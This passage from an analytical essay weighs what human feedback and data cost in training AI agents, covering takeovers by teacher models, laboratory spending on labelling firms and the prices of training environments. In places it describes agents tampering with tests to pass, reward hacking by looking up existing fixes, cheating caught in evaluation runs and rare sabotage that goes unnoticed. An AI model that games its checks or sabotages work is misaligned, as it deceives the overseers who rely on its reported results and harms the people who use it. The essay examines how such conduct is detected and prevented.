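The same reasoning would apply to a human expert. If the expert needs 30 minutes to read the history and five minutes for each step, a one-step takeover takes 35 minutes and a three-step takeover takes 45. Demonstrating a complete 100-step task would take more than eight hours, enough time for 11 three-step takeovers. These times are assumptions, since the study had no human teachers and its savings are in computing costs.

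Calling the teacher only when the student had failed reduced costs further, by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld compared with letting the teacher finish every attempt. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by half a point, but keeping only the first three steps of each continuation recovered most of that loss. The researchers suspect that the teacher was often struggling too when it produced the later steps.

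*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) also found that training on more of a demonstration can give worse results. Command-line agents trained only on the openings of long trajectories gave up too soon. Those trained on longer stretches recovered better from errors, but those trained on the longest stretches carried on when they should have stopped. Training on the openings first, then on selected continuations, raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126, or to 122 with half of the long data.

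These studies weaken the claim that long tasks need dense supervision throughout. Supervising a modest number of well-chosen steps can teach an agent to recover from its own mistakes. However, the evidence comes from small student models and tasks with checkable results, and developers still need a way to decide where to intervene.

### Conduct that no test checks

Most of these replies concern whether an agent finishes its task. If misconduct is equally common in runs that pass and runs that fail, outcome labels carry no information about it, however many a developer collects. Outcome labels can also reward misconduct when it makes success more likely. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time by working honestly and 80% of the time by tampering with the test, training on outcomes will favour tampering, and the agent will learn to tamper more reliably as labels are added.

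Automatic tests can check for specified misconduct, such as deleting files outside the agent's own folder or using a password without permission, but they can't detect a problem nobody anticipated or judge whether an unusual action was reasonable. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to look for cheating in the roughly 1,000 runs of each evaluation, but staff also flag runs themselves, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores.

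AI step labels could cover much more, because a model can read every action in context. They are the most promising way to supervise conduct, but they work only as far as the labeller recognises misconduct and reports it honestly. Claude models often gave the wrong label in Lynch and colleagues' tests, so people have to check a sample of the labels, including those that marked actions as harmless.

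Brief takeovers help correct an agent's conduct only if they cover the steps where it misbehaves. A teacher that steps in only after failures will never see a run in which the agent cheated and passed. Random takeovers do reach such runs, but a three-step takeover in a 100-step run has only about a 3% chance of covering a particular bad action. A human expert would also read the steps before the takeover, on average about half the run, and could report anything alarming there. The training method in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* uses only what the teacher does next, so a developer would have to collect those reports separately.

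If training on principles carries over to new tasks, a developer may not need to label each step a model takes. Anthropic's experience is encouraging, although its safety data from ordinary chat was no longer enough once its models used tools. People still have to read trajectories to find out whether such training has worked. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would require reviewing 3,000 trajectories and finding no failures, which would take 1,500 hours at 30 minutes each.

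## What laboratories' spending on human data shows

AI laboratories pay for a great deal of human work. Their spending offers another way to test whether the cost of that work limits their systems, meaning that more money or expert hours would make them materially better. The test is imperfect because total spending covers everything a laboratory buys, from legal reasoning to safety testing, and doesn't show what the last dollar added.

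### Labelling revenue and computing costs

In ddkang's post, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang estimate that human data costs more than computing. They compared the combined estimated 2024 revenue of large labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the reported computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times as large.

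The revenue in this ratio includes everything the labelling companies sold to any customer, but the computing figure includes only the final run that produced each model. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that this figure omits earlier research and the cost of building data centres.

The comparison leaves out a large amount of research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. It also estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the middle of those ranges and $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $430 million, less than a tenth of the $5 billion. Scale AI's 2024 revenue from all its customers was about $870 million, roughly a sixth of OpenAI's spending on research computing. If the comparison included all research computing, labelling would probably be the smaller expense.

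Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the labelling increase largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $34.6 million a year later. The 88-fold figure can't plausibly describe the whole market. If labelling companies earned $2 billion in 2024, it would mean they had earned only $23 million the year before.

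### A high ratio can be a small bill

Zhu and Kang add two models whose developers published both their computing costs and their dataset sizes. MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model, and SkyRL-SQL is a small model that turns questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang assumed that a human label costs $100. The last column shows the price per label at which data and computing would have cost the same.

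| Model | Computing | Examples | Data at $100 each | Data ÷ computing | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 | $14 million | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $60,000 | 167 | $0.60 |

The $14 million is what MiniMax-M1's data would have cost if experts had labelled every example by hand, but Zhu and Kang don't establish that they did. As they correctly point out, data would still cost more than computing if their price per example were ten times too high. But at 67 cents each, a published price for an ordinary comparison, the examples would have cost about $94,000, less than a fifth of the computing bill.

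The SkyRL-SQL ratio is so high mainly because the computing cost only $360. If chips became twice as fast, the ratio would double without anyone paying more for human work. In absolute terms, $60,000 buys 400 hours from an expert who charges $150 an hour, a trivial expense for a large laboratory.

*SkyRL-SQL* also supports the argument for small datasets. Liu, Hegde and colleagues (2025) report that training on about 600 examples raised the model's accuracy by up to 9.2% on five tests. The model outperformed GPT-4o and an open model trained on 2.5 million examples. However, a computer can check a database query by running it, so the model could learn from many automatically scored attempts at each example.

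### What laboratories pay experts

More recent figures show that laboratories buy human work on a large scale. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October.

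Gross revenue is what customers pay before Mercor pays its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts the contractors' share at about two thirds, which comes to roughly $410 million in six months. Assuming average pay of $90 an hour, contractors worked about 4.5 million hours, equivalent to 4,500 people working full time for those six months. At half that pay, the hours would double.

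Specialists can earn far more than $90. The first three rates in the table come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The medians come from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks advertisements for roles open to US residents in early December 2026. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

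| Work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 |
| Mathematics and science, median | $90 |
| Red-teaming and AI safety, median | $90 |

Advertised pay rates vary widely between platforms. For work in law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. The two firms may want very different people, so a single figure for the price of expertise means little.

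The large laboratories can afford human feedback even at these rates. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. Mercor's revenue from all its model-making customers in the first half of the year was about 3.5% of half that sum. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's filing to sell shares, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. If human feedback limits such a company, it is probably because the company can't obtain enough good work.

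Such a company should keep buying human work until another hour of it is worth about what it costs. Another hour would be worth much more than that only if something stopped the company from buying it, such as a shortage of suitable people or of ways to check their work.

### Training environments

Much of the new spending goes to training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a scoring method. For example, an agent might build a pivot table in a copy of Excel, and a program would compare the table with a reference solution. People design the task and the scoring once, and a computer or an AI judge then scores the attempts.

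Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and the start-ups that supply them, for a newsletter published by Epoch AI. Prices varied widely with quality, as the table shows. The price of a simple copy of a website comes from a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the other prices come from the interviews.

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
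| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for three months | Often six or seven figures |

One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 environment supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Laboratories can also use these tasks to test models, or to produce successful trajectories that another model learns to imitate.

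Suppliers can also sell the same task to several laboratories, so their revenue can overstate the amount of human work involved. Exclusive rights to a task cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. This premium suggests that laboratories value good tasks, although some of it may be the price of keeping them from competitors.

Tasks become less useful for training as models improve. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, since a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Even at 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 27% chance of containing no successes. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Laboratories then need harder tasks, so they pay part of the human cost again with each generation of models.

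The founders and researchers whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that the main obstacle was increasing the number of tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer laboratory worried about motivating contractors and making sure they weren't just using AI to write the tasks. Lambert's account of suppliers that couldn't find enough people suggests a shortage of experts, so how hard they are to find may depend on the field and the date.

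Scoring is also difficult because a model may get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a coding task, it might look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Interviewees said that preventing this takes many rounds of checking and repair. More hours from the same contractors might add little without more people who can do that checking.

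Buyers have also started to check what they are getting. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄小艺 and 王兆洋, 2026), a report on China's data companies, describes model developers calculating the return on their purchases and running ablations, which measure what a dataset contributes by training without it. Some developers blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. The report also relays claims that some sellers get experts to vouch for AI-generated data. A laboratory's spending therefore shows the benefit it hoped for, even when the data brought none.

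### Why cheap tasks can waste computing

Laboratories spend most of the money on computing, but that spending could itself be a reason to spend more on human work. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that data and computing are complements: each is worth more when there is enough of the other. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds RL tasks, so they have a commercial interest in persuading laboratories to pay more for them.

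Their calculation starts with the length of an agent's attempts. They expected an average attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, and assumed that a laboratory makes 64 attempts at each task and compares them. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which was what customers paid to use the model Grok 4:

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task per training run

If the laboratory uses the task in five runs, computing costs $2,400. The attempts they were seeing when they wrote were about 100,000 tokens long, and at that length the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs. This is close to $500, and they thought spending less than that on a task was already inefficient. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task as attempts got longer.

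The logic is easiest to see from the total:

cost of using a task = price of the task + computing spent on it

Suppose a laboratory can buy a crude task for $100 or a careful one for $1,100. If computing adds $2,400 to either, the totals are $2,500 and $3,500. The careful task costs 11 times as much to buy, but is worth the money if the model learns over 40% more from it. If computing added only $100 per task, the totals would be $200 and $1,200, and the model would have to learn six times as much from the careful task.

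The argument is sound within limits, but its numbers are less certain. Erdil and colleagues value computing at the price to customers because a laboratory could have sold it instead, but this only works if customers would have bought it. If running the model costs the laboratory a third of the selling price and the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the $2,400 becomes $800. Laboratories also do not have to spend equally on tasks and computing just because each makes the other more useful. The prices that Barber and Denain later reported, mostly $200 to $2,000, were substantial but below the few thousand dollars that Erdil and colleagues predicted.

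Better tasks might also bring less improvement than their suppliers expect. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* questions the claim that models will suddenly improve once laboratories replace their crude environments with good ones. A sudden jump would be strong evidence that poor tasks had been holding models back. Steady progress is harder to interpret, because laboratories improve their tasks, models and computing at the same time.

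Reuse also spreads the price of a task over many scored attempts. If a $2,000 task is attempted 64 times in each of five runs, it yields 320 scored attempts at about $6 each. If an expert had to review each attempt for eight hours at $150 an hour, each score would cost $1,200. The saving depends on a scoring method that doesn't need the expert, which is much easier to build for a spreadsheet than for legal advice.

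### Whether the money buys skills or good conduct

For capability, laboratories' fast-growing spending on human data counts against the general claim that a few thousand examples suffice. Laboratories wouldn't keep increasing their spending so quickly if they thought that so few examples were enough for everything they want models to do. Some may be overspending for fear of falling behind, but they can test the data they buy, and they continue to buy more.

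Laboratories' spending on human data doesn't rule out the narrower claim that a few examples are enough for each skill. Foody (2026) counts more than 800 occupations in the United States in Mercor's latest funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, each with work that nobody has yet used to test models. If a laboratory bought 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each for every occupation, each occupation would have a dataset about the size of LIMA's, and the laboratory would spend $800 million, more than Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026.

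The same spending is much weaker evidence about alignment. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes that laboratories want models that do economically valuable work. Barber and Denain's interviewees described growing demand for tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said laboratories pay close attention to what is valuable and measurable. The data they buy for these purposes mostly teaches skills. A laboratory could double its spending on such data because accountants will pay for a better model, even if more feedback on the model's conduct would make no difference.

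Skills and conduct overlap. When a supplier repairs a scoring method so that an agent can't cheat, the repair helps the task teach the skill and also stops training from rewarding dishonesty, a problem Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their own methods to solve. Some of the money spent on high-quality tasks therefore protects alignment, whatever the laboratory's reason for spending it. This may be the best argument that spending on capability provides some evidence about alignment, but it applies to cheating on tasks and much less to other misconduct, such as leaking confidential information.

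If laboratories spend little on human feedback about conduct, the reason is also unclear. They may not need much, since Anthropic greatly reduced misconduct with conversations that models wrote and revised, or they may be buying too little. Customers notice immediately when a model can't complete a spreadsheet, but a rare act of sabotage may go unseen for months and harm people who never bought the product. A laboratory that responds mainly to its customers could therefore neglect conduct even if more expert hours would improve it considerably.

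The median advertised rate for red-teaming and safety work is the same as for mathematics and science, so there is no sign of a premium for safety. Within red-teaming and safety, the median was $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery, another supplier. These rates don't measure how many hours laboratories buy or what the work achieves.

### What laboratories could publish

Public estimates rarely split spending into even the broadest categories. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, but gives no separate figure for training environments, let alone for work on conduct.

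A useful breakdown would show how many dollars and hours go to teaching skills, to shaping conduct and to checking finished models. One task can serve several of these purposes, so laboratories could classify the scoring criteria instead of the tasks. If an agent writes a legal memo, for example, the memo's accuracy would count as skill, and whether the agent opened files without permission would count as conduct.

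Even a perfect breakdown would only show where the money goes. To learn whether more feedback would help, a laboratory would have to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of human feedback on conduct, then test them in situations that neither the training nor the feedback covered. The value of an extra hour is then roughly:

(misconduct with H hours − misconduct with H + ΔH hours) / ΔH

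Suppose one model gets 10,000 hours of feedback and another gets 20,000. At $150 an hour, the difference costs $1.5 million. If misconduct falls from 3% to 1%, the cost of feedback had been limiting the results, and the laboratory should probably buy more. If it falls from 3% to 2.9%, the extra feedback made very little difference. A thousand test runs of each model would easily reveal the larger drop but couldn't distinguish the smaller one from no change.

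Laboratories that already run ablations on the data they buy could run them on feedback about a model's conduct too, and they could publish the results without releasing the data. They could also report how often they wanted more expert review of a model's conduct and couldn't get it, and whether they delayed the release or went ahead without it.
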